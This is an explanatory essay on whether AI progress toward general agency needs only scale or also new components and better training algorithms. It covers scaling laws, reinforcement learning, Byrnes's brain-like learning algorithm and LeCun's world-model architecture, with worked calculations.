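# Are current AI systems limited by missing components and weak training algorithms, or only by scale?

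## What is being asked, and how current systems are built

The leading artificial intelligence systems of 2026 are large language models, which are neural networks trained on large collections of text, computer code and images. People use them to write, program, do research and carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The models have grown more capable as developers have trained them with more computation and data, and researchers disagree about how much more capable this can make them. Some expect systems of this kind to become general agents if developers make them larger and train them longer. Others think the systems lack a component, possibly one that researchers passed over because it runs badly on the available chips. A third group thinks the training algorithms are too weak because they learn too little from each piece of experience.

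### How developers train a model

Nearly all leading models share one design, the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Software first cuts the input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, weighted by relevance scores that the network computes, and a further step then transforms each list separately. The last layer gives a probability for every token that might come next. One run of an input through all the layers is called a forward pass. The designers fix the number of layers in advance, so the network takes the same number of successive steps for an easy token as for a hard one. Transformers replaced older language networks in large part because they can process all the tokens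 of a training text in parallel instead of word by word.

What the network does with its input depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, of which a large model has hundreds of billions. They start out random. Pretraining, usually the largest stage of training, gives them useful values by having the model predict the next token in one stretch of existing text after another. The measure of error is the loss,

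L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over all N tokens. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power L. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to pick among eight equally likely tokens. An algorithm called gradient descent works out for every weight which small change would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the procedure on fresh text.

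In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), regards this simple process as the main source of the models' intelligence, which most other methods merely make use of. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), also values the loss as a research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he points out that the loss is independent of the next stage, reinforcement learning.

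Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. At first the reward came mostly from people, who marked the answers they liked. Developers now increasingly use tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that must pass tests or doing a calculation with a known answer. The chip company NVIDIA describes this kind of training in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), its report on an open model. After fine-tuning the model on worked examples, NVIDIA trained it in a single stage on software engineering, search, tool use, mathematics, science, office work and several other kinds of task. The model made 16 attempts at each task, and each attempt could be up to 48,000 tokens long, later raised to 64,000. The training algorithm, a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each attempt with the others at the same task. If 4 of the 16 succeed, and a success counts as 1 and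 a failure as 0, the average score is 0.25. Leaving aside a rescaling step, each success is then 0.75 above the average and each failure 0.25 below it. The algorithm shifts the weights to make the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less so.

Accounts of what this stage contributes differ in emphasis. Kaplan describes it as teaching models to solve science problems and write code. The news outlet Transformer, in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, credits it with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use. But it says that most of what a model knows still comes from pretraining, and that reinforcement learning refines how the model reasons with that knowledge.

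### How a trained model runs

When training ends, the developer freezes the weights, so every user of that version runs the same weights and conversations don't change them. Continual learning, which means lasting learning during use, would need an additional mechanism. To produce an answer, the model makes a forward pass, which gives probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token from these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text.

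Each new token can depend on everything before it, so a model can use its own output as scratch paper. Leading models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This lets them use more computation on harder questions and build on the written results of earlier steps.

All of this has to fit in the context window, the text that the model can take into account at once. A model can adapt a good deal to what is in the window. Given a few examples of an invented notation, it will often use the notation correctly. This is called in-context learning, and its effect is gone once the examples leave the window.

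Tools and written notes further extend what the system can do. The model writes a request, such as to run a program or search the web. The software around it, known as a harness, carries out the request and puts the result into the context window. In the same way, a model can save notes to a file and read them days later. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with many different harnesses so that it would not depend on the quirks of any one. The current approach, then, is to pretrain a transformer to predict text and other data, train it further by reinforcement learning, and run it with long reasoning and tools.

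### What a GPU does well

Developers train and run these models on GPUs (graphics processing units) or similar chips. A GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units that perform the same operation on different numbers at the same time. It calculates much faster than it can fetch numbers from memory, so it works efficiently only when it uses each fetched number many times. Large matrix multiplications suit it very well. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows each takes about 2n³ operations on 2n² input numbers. With n = 4,096, each input number is used in 4,096 multiplications, and every entry of the result can be computed independently. Most of the work in training a transformer has this form. Most of the chip can sit idle when each small step of a computation has to wait for the one before it, or when the data are scattered unpredictably through memory. Some ideas are therefore easier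 to test at large scale than others. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, noted in its *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* that work on algorithms is increasingly tied to such hardware, and that the two now develop together.

### What counts as general agency

The goal in dispute is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), but people use the term in too many ways for it to define the goal precisely. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists eight kinds of definition that Google DeepMind researchers found in the literature in 2023. They include acting convincingly like a human, being conscious, matching people on cognitive tasks, learning new tasks and doing economically valuable work. A system could easily satisfy one of these and fail another. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*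 notes that the term began in technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted.

General agency is a narrower notion. It is the ability to pursue goals over long periods in unfamiliar situations and to learn what is needed on the way. A person who takes over a failing warehouse in a foreign country needs it. Without a list of tasks or an answer key, the new manager has to find out what is wrong, learn the local rules and software, notice in March that a decision from January was a mistake, and get better at the job. The definition does not require consciousness, a body or a human way of thinking. The learning can be stored in new weights, a file of notes or a very long context window, provided that the competence lasts as long as the task requires. General agency also comes in degrees. A model that solves a famous mathematical problem shows great ability, but a well-posed problem with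 a checkable answer requires only part of what the warehouse manager does.

### How strong the claim is

"Something is missing" can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

The claim that AI systems are limited by more than scale can mean that current methods cannot, even in principle, produce general agency at any size. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs the startup Unreasonable Labs, takes roughly this position on inventing truly new ideas. He told the outlet Transformer that a language model is like a net. More data and parameters make it denser, he said, but some small holes always remain. A claim this strong needs a proof, or something close to one, that covers the whole system. A limit on what one forward pass can compute may not apply to a model that writes out thousands of intermediate steps and runs programs.

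It can also mean that the recipe would get there only with more chips, electricity or experience than anyone could supply. Driving illustrates the problem, although the system in Waymo's driverless cars is not a language model. Florida requires learners to complete 50 hours of supervised driving. Waymo's system, according to the same article, has driven more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation. That much experience did produce a working driver. But a system that needs so much might never get enough where experience is scarce, as in steering a company through a crisis. Claims about what is practical also go out of date, because chips get cheaper and algorithms improve.

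The mildest reading is that current systems can't do something yet, and that developers can add the missing part to what they already have. Chain of thought was once such a part, and developers added it to transformers without replacing them. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists it as the landmark of 2024. A test that current models fail is direct evidence for this mild claim. It gives little evidence about cost and almost none about what is possible in principle, but people in the debate often move from one of these claims to another without saying so.

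### How large a change is needed

No leading laboratory relies on scale alone, and progress has been fastest in a period when methods were changing. The research group Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose about 90% faster from April 2024 than before. Progress also sped up by 40% in October 2024 on a benchmark from the evaluator METR, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete. Both dates roughly match the rise of reasoning models and a growing emphasis on reinforcement learning. The timing does not prove that these methods caused the faster progress, and both long reasoning and reinforcement learning use a lot of computation, so they are partly a matter of scale.

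Architectures are changing as well. Nemotron 3 Ultra replaces attention in some layers with Mamba, a design that updates a fixed-size summary at each token. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, to study new architectures. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, says existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation", but puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at about 50%. *What comes after AGI?*, by his colleague Genewein (2026), lists technological paradigm shifts and scaling among four routes forward, but it covers the later step from AGI to superintelligence.

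The useful question is therefore how much AI systems would have to change to achieve general agency. Astral Codex Ten compares the history of the field to a family tree in which AGI and today's language models will share an ancestor. If that ancestor is the transformer or something later, the change is modest. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, would place the ancestor further back, at deep learning without language models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else.

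A survey that sceptics often cite does not distinguish between these positions. For its March 2025 report, AAAI surveyed 475 people, 67% of them mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research; about a fifth were students. It reported that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Someone who thought scaling needed one more idea as big as chain of thought could give the same answer as someone who thought neural networks were a dead end. Respondents also chose which themes to answer (slightly over 55% took the questions on reasoning, and 31% those on AI with a physical body), so the 76% may describe a smaller, self-selected group.

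Other parts of the report suggest what respondents had in mind. Among those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% estimated that symbolic techniques, which work with explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of the methods for reaching human-level reasoning. The panel behind the report named weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning and memory for past episodes, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Francesca Rossi, who led the panel, complained to Brodsky, in *Beyond big models*, that models could solve Olympiad problems and still fail at simple arithmetic. A calculator tool fixes the arithmetic failure, but the tool could be classed as either a new component or part of the recipe. The survey predates most of the results of 2025 and all of those of 2026, so it records what researchers expected before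 most of the gains from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

### The three views and the facts that divide them

On the scaling view, current methods are enough for general agency if they are scaled up and improved in ordinary ways. On the missing-component view, general agency needs a part that current systems lack and that scaling will not produce. On the weak-training view, the main limit is how models learn, whatever their architecture. The last two views are compatible. LeCun's programme, for example, combines a new kind of world model (an internal model that predicts how a situation will change) with a system that learns by acting.

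Much of the disagreement comes down to questions of fact:

- How much of past progress came from scale, and how much from better algorithms and data? If new ideas did much of the work, a forecast that counts only chips leaves out a main cause.
- Do GPUs keep useful kinds of computation out of large models? The missing-component view gains most if they do.
- Can a transformer carry out long computations in which every step needs the last one's result, given that it can write the steps down?
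- Can a trained model go on learning without losing what it knew, or can notes and a long context window do the same job?
- How well do today's systems handle problems unlike those they trained on, and tasks that last for days or weeks?
- If a part is missing, how long would developers need to find it and build it in?

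## The case that scaling the present recipe is enough

The scaling view grew out of the history of AI, and its best-known statement is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton noted that computation gets cheaper so fast that researchers soon have vastly more of it, yet most of them work as if the supply were fixed. They build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps at first but later holds the programs back. The chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on deep search through possible moves, which dismayed researchers who had spent years encoding what good players know. Some twenty years later, search combined with learning from self-play succeeded at Go. Statistical methods overtook speech recognisers built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision trained networks replaced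 hand-designed edge detectors. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only general methods that keep improving as computation grows, above all search and learning. He has since broken with language models because they imitate people instead of learning from their own experience.

In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 gave this argument a new example. It had 175 billion parameters (weights), 117 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next token, yet it was capable of in-context learning, which nobody had designed into it. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern (2020) argued more broadly that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can train ever larger networks on ever more varied data, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on everything at once.

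Gwern also suggested how this could happen. A small network can lower its loss by memorising sums such as 17 + 25, and early in training that is the quickest way to improve. But the web contains far more sums than a network can store, so with enough text a general procedure for adding becomes the more compact solution. Similarly, agents that practised on a few hundred video game levels mastered those and got worse at others, but with thousands they began to cope with levels they had never seen. On this account, the variety and difficulty of the data matter as much as the size of the network. Gwern contrasted this "strong" hypothesis with a weak one, which he attributed to DeepMind at the time. The weak hypothesis holds that AGI needs very large networks, but that researchers must still invent its parts one by one.

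### Scaling laws

Kaplan, then working with OpenAI, had already measured how size affects prediction. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The loss followed a power law, with each doubling of the parameters cutting it by about 5%. It fell in a similar way with more data and computation, and some of the trends held over more than six orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly mattered by comparison. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters.

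Two years later, a DeepMind team fitted a formula that combines size and data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used the results of more than 400 training runs to estimate

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss after pretraining, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. The constants A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The team's published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

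For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the size of the Chinchilla model that the team went on to build, the shortfall from size is 0.083 and the shortfall from data is 0.163. The predicted loss is therefore 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Multiplying both the parameters and the tokens by ten reduces the shortfalls to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss to about 1.81. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so this improvement requires a hundred times as much computation. The total loss falls by only 6%, and perplexity from 6.9 to 6.1, but training can remove only the part of the loss above the floor E, and that part halves.

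The formula also changed how developers divide computation between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the data for ten times the computation. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow equally. They tested this by building Chinchilla with the same computation as an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. This led to a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio only minimizes loss for a fixed amount of training computation. Developers often train a smaller model on far more text because it is cheaper to run.

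The published coefficients were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in one of the DeepMind paper's charts and found that the fitted curve missed them. The DeepMind team's fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding in the paper made the error worse. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these values, the loss in the example above falls from about 1.97 to 1.89. They also imply about 20 tokens per parameter, as the DeepMind team's other two methods do, instead of the original 70 or so. The correction left the form of the law unchanged, but it moved the estimated floor by 0.13, more than the whole improvement in the original example, so the curve is a much better guide to the next model than to where progress in prediction will end.

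### What a lower loss buys

Gwern argues that even a 6% fall in loss can matter a lot, because most of what makes text predictable is easy to learn and the hard parts account for very little of the loss. Early in training, a model greatly lowers its loss by learning that "e" is more common than "z", how to spell, and which words tend to appear together. Later gains come from skills like choosing the right pronoun. Gwern gives a 73-character sentence in which a woman named Janelle eats ice cream because she likes sweet things. A model that guessed at random between "he" and "she" would lose one bit at that point, where a bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. Averaged over the sentence, this is less than 0.02 bits per character, although any reader would notice the mistake. Remembering that someone died ten sentences ago matters more rarely, so it affects the average even less. The last small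 reductions in loss may therefore require most of what people call reasoning.

Long tasks magnify small improvements further. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such tasks, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes 90%.

The scaling laws do not predict which abilities a model will gain. They predict its average loss over all the text, which a model can lower by learning obscure facts as well as by learning to reason. One of Gwern's own reasons for doubt was that a model might keep absorbing surface detail and never learn the deeper regularities. He knew of no one who had quantitatively predicted what GPT-3 would be able to do, and he did not know what the next drop in loss would bring. Kaplan and colleagues compared the problem to economic growth, where the smooth total does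 not reveal the particular technologies behind it. The scaling laws therefore support a forecast of better prediction, but the case that this will lead to general agency depends on the record so far, in which better predictors have kept gaining abilities that people value.

### Reinforcement learning and computation at run time

Pretraining is now only one of three ways to use more computation. For reinforcement learning, the largest published study of scaling is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour is a GPU-hour). They trained models on mathematics problems and measured the share of attempts that succeeded on 1,000 other problems from the same collection. The success rate R followed an S-shaped curve,

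R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning and R₀ is the success rate at the start. A is now the ceiling that the curve approaches, C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The team fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model and correctly predicted how it would continue up to 100,000.

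Ordinary engineering decisions moved the ceiling. Computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Allowing longer chains of thought also raised it, though progress was slower at first. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning. These are the "ordinary improvements" that the scaling view allows for. Extra computation can still be wasted on a poor training method, since some methods that looked best in short runs fell behind in long ones. The ceiling applies only to a particular model, method and set of problems, all of which developers can change.

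The evidence on reinforcement learning covers a much narrower range of computation than the evidence on pretraining, which spans six orders of magnitude. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line, on which every doubling of computation adds the same number of points. Meta has reported such a straight-line pattern in the training scores of its Muse Spark model. Cheng and colleagues fitted both curves to the first 200 steps of training, where they were nearly indistinguishable, and then continued training to step 350. A model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. Predictions for mathematics held up well to about twice the original computation, but those for coding and planning were less reliable. Nobody can yet tell from published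 curves what a thousand times more reinforcement learning would do.

Pretraining and reinforcement learning seem to strengthen each other. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models with a lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models with more pretraining data improved faster. They project that as the total budget grows, a larger share of it should go to reinforcement learning. Outside language models, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size and training settings also follow power laws in computation.

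Developers can also use more computation when the model runs, by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts give a 63% chance. In practice, the chance of success varies between problems. On a task called BoxNet, one of the models that Cheng and colleagues trained succeeded in 9.9% of single attempts and solved 51.0% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. It would have solved practically all of them if its chance had been 9.9% on every problem. Its chance must have been close to zero on about half of the problems, where repeated attempts help little. Repeated attempts also require a way to recognise a successful one, such as software tests or a proof checker.

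### Parts that emerge and parts that developers add

When critics name a missing part, supporters of the scaling view reply that it will either emerge as models grow or be easy to add without replacing the network. In-context learning emerged, for example, while developers added calculators and files of notes. Making many attempts and checking each one amounts to a simple search. Search and learning, the two methods Sutton favours, fit this picture well, although he no longer thinks that language models do.

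Biology offers some support. In *Will scaling work?*, the podcaster Patel (2023) imagines a debate between a believer in scaling and a sceptic. The believer cites the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who found that the human brain has about as many neurons as one would expect of a primate brain of its size. Much of the difference between people and other primates could therefore come from having more neurons. But in rodents the number of neurons grows more slowly with brain size, so a good deal depends on the design being enlarged. The believer accepts this but argues that the transformer is AI's equivalent of the primate brain, since it scales better than the recurrent networks it replaced.

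Researchers can test whether a part has really emerged, and the results are mixed. Transformer describes two experiments on whether next-token predictors form a model of the world behind their data. In 2022 researchers trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. Its internal activity came to represent the position of the pieces, and it used that representation to play. In a later experiment, transformers learned to predict turn-by-turn driving directions in New York City almost perfectly, yet their internal map contained nonsensical routes. An internal model can therefore be good enough for nearly every prediction in the training data and still be wrong in ways that would matter to a driver who meets a closed road.

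### The price of further progress

Critics of the scaling view often start from the small exponents in scaling laws. According to Kaplan and colleagues, the loss falls roughly as computation to the power −0.05, so halving it would take about a million (2²⁰) times as much computation. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scale, later told an interviewer that 2020 to 2025 was the age of scaling, and that with scale now so large it was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers."

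The believer in Patel's dialogue answers that GPT-4 was only about a 100-fold enlargement of GPT-3, and that the world could afford to enlarge GPT-4 another 10,000-fold for less than 1% of annual world output. The believer adds that better algorithms and chips multiply what each dollar buys. In Hoffmann's formula, some of the loss is also unavoidable, so the right target is to halve the avoidable part. That took a hundred times the computation in the worked example, which is expensive but within the range the industry has covered before. However, each further halving requires about another hundredfold increase in computation, so money would run out after a few steps unless the algorithms improve.

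### The supply of text

Data may run out sooner than money. When parameters and tokens grow together, a hundredfold increase in computation requires ten times as much text. Suppose instead that the supply stays at 1.4 trillion tokens. With the original coefficients, even an infinitely large network would get no lower than 1.85, which is worse than the 1.81 from multiplying both by ten. (With the corrected coefficients the two come out almost equal.)

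In 2023 Patel's sceptic turned this into a forecast that high-quality text would run out within a year. The sceptic estimated that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need about 10³⁵ operations of training. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is roughly 6 × 10¹⁷ tokens, which the sceptic put at 100,000 times the available supply. The sceptic argued that no plausible gain in data efficiency would make up the shortfall, and that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning could add to a model's underlying abilities. The believer replied that models could generate their own training material. Once a model solves a hard problem 1% of the time, developers can reward those successes, and the believer expected the success rate to rise to 10% and then 90%. Patel leaned towards the believer. He put 70% on reaching AGI by 2040 through scaling, better algorithms and better hardware, and 30% on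 the sceptic being right.

The believer has done better so far on the practical point. Progress sped up in 2024, when text was expected to run short, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks worked much as the believer described. No training run has come near 10³⁵ operations, yet models have since proved open conjectures in mathematics. Khatri and colleagues trained models repeatedly on about 53,000 problems, and the models learned from their own attempts, so more computation did not require more human writing.

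The sceptic was still right that the stock of human text is finite, and developers did have to find another source of training signal. They are now short of tasks whose results can be checked reliably. Such tasks are easy to produce in large numbers for mathematics and programming, but much harder for running a company or settling a dispute. Nobody has published a scaling law for how many of them it would take to train general agency.

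### From predicting well to acting well

Patel's sceptic also argued that prediction was the wrong measure. Models already beat people at guessing the next token, but they were poor workers. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real problems in software projects, GPT-4 solved 1.7% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude 2 solved 4.8%. The sceptic blamed pretraining, which offers very few examples of a month's work from beginning to end.

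That gap has largely closed. Models now solve most of the human-checked version of SWE-bench, and in February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value as a test, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. Supporters of scaling reply to the sceptic that pretraining supplies the knowledge, and reinforcement learning then trains models to act by rewarding finished work instead of likely words.

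A more lasting version of the objection concerns reliability. In a model of uneven AI performance published in January 2026 and summarised on the economics site Econlib, the economist Joshua Gans pictures an AI system's knowledge as a set of known points, with errors in the gaps between them. Scale adds points and shrinks the average gap, so average quality rises, but some wide gaps remain. Users run into these more often than they would expect from the average, because a random question is more likely to fall into a wide gap than a narrow one. For an agent that works alone for weeks, the wide gaps may matter more than the average. Supporters of scaling can answer that such an agent doesn't have to be right every time if it notices its mistakes and recovers, which developers can train it to do by rewarding the final result.

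It is less clear how far that training carries over to other work. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, on the same mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. If skills transfer this unevenly at much larger scale too, developers will have to build practice tasks for most kinds of work they want agents to do. That could still produce very capable agents, but it fits poorly with the idea that a general agent should be able to learn an unfamiliar job while doing it.

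## The case that a component is missing

People learn unfamiliar jobs while doing them. Supporters of the missing-component view think this depends on something language models lack, but they disagree about what. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks it is the learning algorithm of the cortex. Yann LeCun wants a model that predicts the consequences of actions. Gary Marcus and Yuan Cao want explicit concepts and rules, like those of logic and computer programs.

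### A learning algorithm like the brain's

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, counts a system as AGI only if it could write a business plan, found a company and build it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He believes that language models will never do this, whatever data, reinforcement learning or tools developers add. People can do it, so some algorithm can, and he thinks that algorithm runs in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain.

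Byrnes argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has discovered. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, starting from random connections. The genome that specifies the brain's design is small, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people with this brain invented farming, science and rockets, which had little to do with life on the savannah. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the six layers do. Byrnes argues that if one of them were correct and complete, someone could run it on a computer and it would see, talk and do science. Other researchers are trying to work out the algorithm, and Byrnes hopes they fail, at least until there is a much better plan for making such a system safe.

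The cortex works with other parts of the brain. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes describes brain-like AGI as a kind of actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. Systems in this broader family have a world model that learns to predict what will happen, an actor that proposes actions, and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The system acts, compares the reward it receives with the critic's estimate, and uses the difference to improve the critic and the actor. The best-known system in the family is DeepMind's MuZero, which mastered chess, Go and Atari games without knowing their rules in advance.

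In people, the rewards come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem, old structures beneath the cortex that make food pleasant to a hungry person and injuries painful. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises Byrnes's view that the brain has a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem that trains it. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, models the world, makes plans and predicts how well they will work.

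Byrnes thinks scale would not supply this algorithm, because language models get nearly all their ability from imitating human text, and developers are making up for the missing core with enormous amounts of computation and engineering. He offers little argument that this must fail, and in the first essay he calls it a belief "which I won't argue for here". The brain is proof that a more efficient learning algorithm exists, but this doesn't show that a less efficient one can't reach the same abilities, just as the existence of birds didn't show that fixed wings couldn't fly.

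Byrnes guesses that the new algorithm could reach human level on a single gaming GPU, including all of its training. He also guesses that it would need at most about 2 × 10²² operations, a thousandth of the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ that GPT-4 took. The same design would work for every task. To build an AI that runs a restaurant, today's developers might collect thousands of emails from successful owners or build a simulated restaurant for it to practice in, but a brain-like system would figure out the job for itself, as a person does. Byrnes expects such systems to look unimpressive until very shortly before they surpass people, with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research in between. In 2025 he guessed that the new approach would arrive in 5 to 25 years.

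Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that a new kind of AI would first appear in a weak and expensive form. Developers could combine it with language models and would run it on the largest computers they had, so its abilities would grow more gradually. He saw no reason a brain-like learner couldn't also imitate vast amounts of human text. Byrnes answered that imitation might hold the learner back. For example, if Alice automatically repeated whatever Bob said in the same situation, she would be less likely to notice that she hadn't understood him.

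Another objection is that someone would have found such a powerful algorithm by now. Byrnes replied that an elegant solution can still be very hard to find, and compared the algorithm with the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that had stayed open despite a million-dollar prize. Language models might also find the algorithm themselves. Byrnes doubts this and expects them to remain ordinary research tools, like programming software or a search engine. That forecast looks weaker now that models have proved open conjectures in mathematics.

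### Cortex or drives?

Some of Byrnes's readers agreed that language models lack something the brain has, but disagreed with him about which part of the brain provides it. One commenter, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia (a group of structures below the cortex that help select actions), thought the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, which is to build a huge predictive model of the world. In this commenter's view, the big gap is that language models have nothing like the subcortical areas, so AGI would be a language model with some extra parts attached.

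Elsewhere in the discussion, Byrnes argued the opposite. He said AI researchers already know about the useful subcortical methods, such as learning from the difference between expected and actual reward, and use them wherever they help. He concluded that the unknown ingredient is the cortex.

Another commenter doubted even that, because several alternatives to the transformer, including Mamba and modern recurrent networks, match its performance without greatly exceeding it. The commenter took this as a sign that all these architectures share a bottleneck and that most of the gains come from scale, and quoted the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who has written that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". A third reader replied that the shared bottleneck could equally be a flaw in the whole approach.

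Evolution offers some evidence of how simple the missing component could be. Because evolution works by small changes that must each be useful or at least harmless, one commenter suggested that the brain's algorithm might consist of something like 20 separate innovations. AI researchers could then find them one at a time, each improving existing systems a little. Someone else objected that people copying a finished brain might not find the parts in a useful order. Similarly, if you copy a modern steam engine piece by piece, it may not run until you add the last piece.

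How much AI has to change depends on which part is missing. If it is a set of drives and rewards, developers can keep the language model and improve its reinforcement learning, which brings this version close to the weak-training view. If it is the cortical algorithm, they would have to replace the language model, which has received nearly all the investment. Nobody understands cortical learning well enough to settle the question from biology. The more practical test is whether language models keep gaining general skills as developers give them richer goals and rewards.

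### LeCun's world-model architecture

Yann LeCun, who received the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said in an April 2026 lecture that current systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He defined a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the resulting state. He said almost no AI agents can do this, so they act without being able to predict the results.

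His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes a machine with six modules:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world from sensor data.
- The world model predicts how that state will change, and fills in what perception missed.
- The cost module scores how bad a state is. Its designers fix one part, which plays the role of pain or hunger, and another part learns to predict future costs.
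- Short-term memory holds past, current and predicted states with their costs.
- The actor proposes actions.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand.

Suppose a robot built this way has to put a cup on a shelf. The actor proposes a series of movements, the world model predicts the state after each one, and the cost module adds up the costs of those states. The actor revises the series until it can't lower the total any further. The robot then carries out the first movement, looks at the result and plans again. For longer projects, LeCun proposes a hierarchy of world models, with the higher ones used to plan large steps and the lower ones to work out the details. Transformer gives the example of office workers who break a goal like launching in a new market into steps, then break those into smaller steps. The design has much in common with Byrnes's, with built-in costs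 in place of innate drives, but LeCun has a candidate for the central learning algorithm, which Byrnes thinks is still undiscovered.

That candidate is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Training starts with two related pieces of data, x and y, such as the visible part of a video and a part that the software has hidden. One network, the encoder, turns x into a list of numbers, s(x), which should capture what matters about it. A second encoder does the same for y. A predictor then tries to work out the second list from the first:

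ŝ(y) = Pred(s(x), z).

Here z carries extra information, such as where the hidden part is or which action the robot took. Training reduces the distance between the prediction ŝ(y) and the actual s(y), so the system never has to reproduce the hidden pixels.

The system could make perfect predictions without learning anything if both encoders gave the same output for every input. One remedy is to penalise outputs that vary too little across inputs. Another is to train only the first encoder directly and slowly update the second one's weights as a running average of the first one's.

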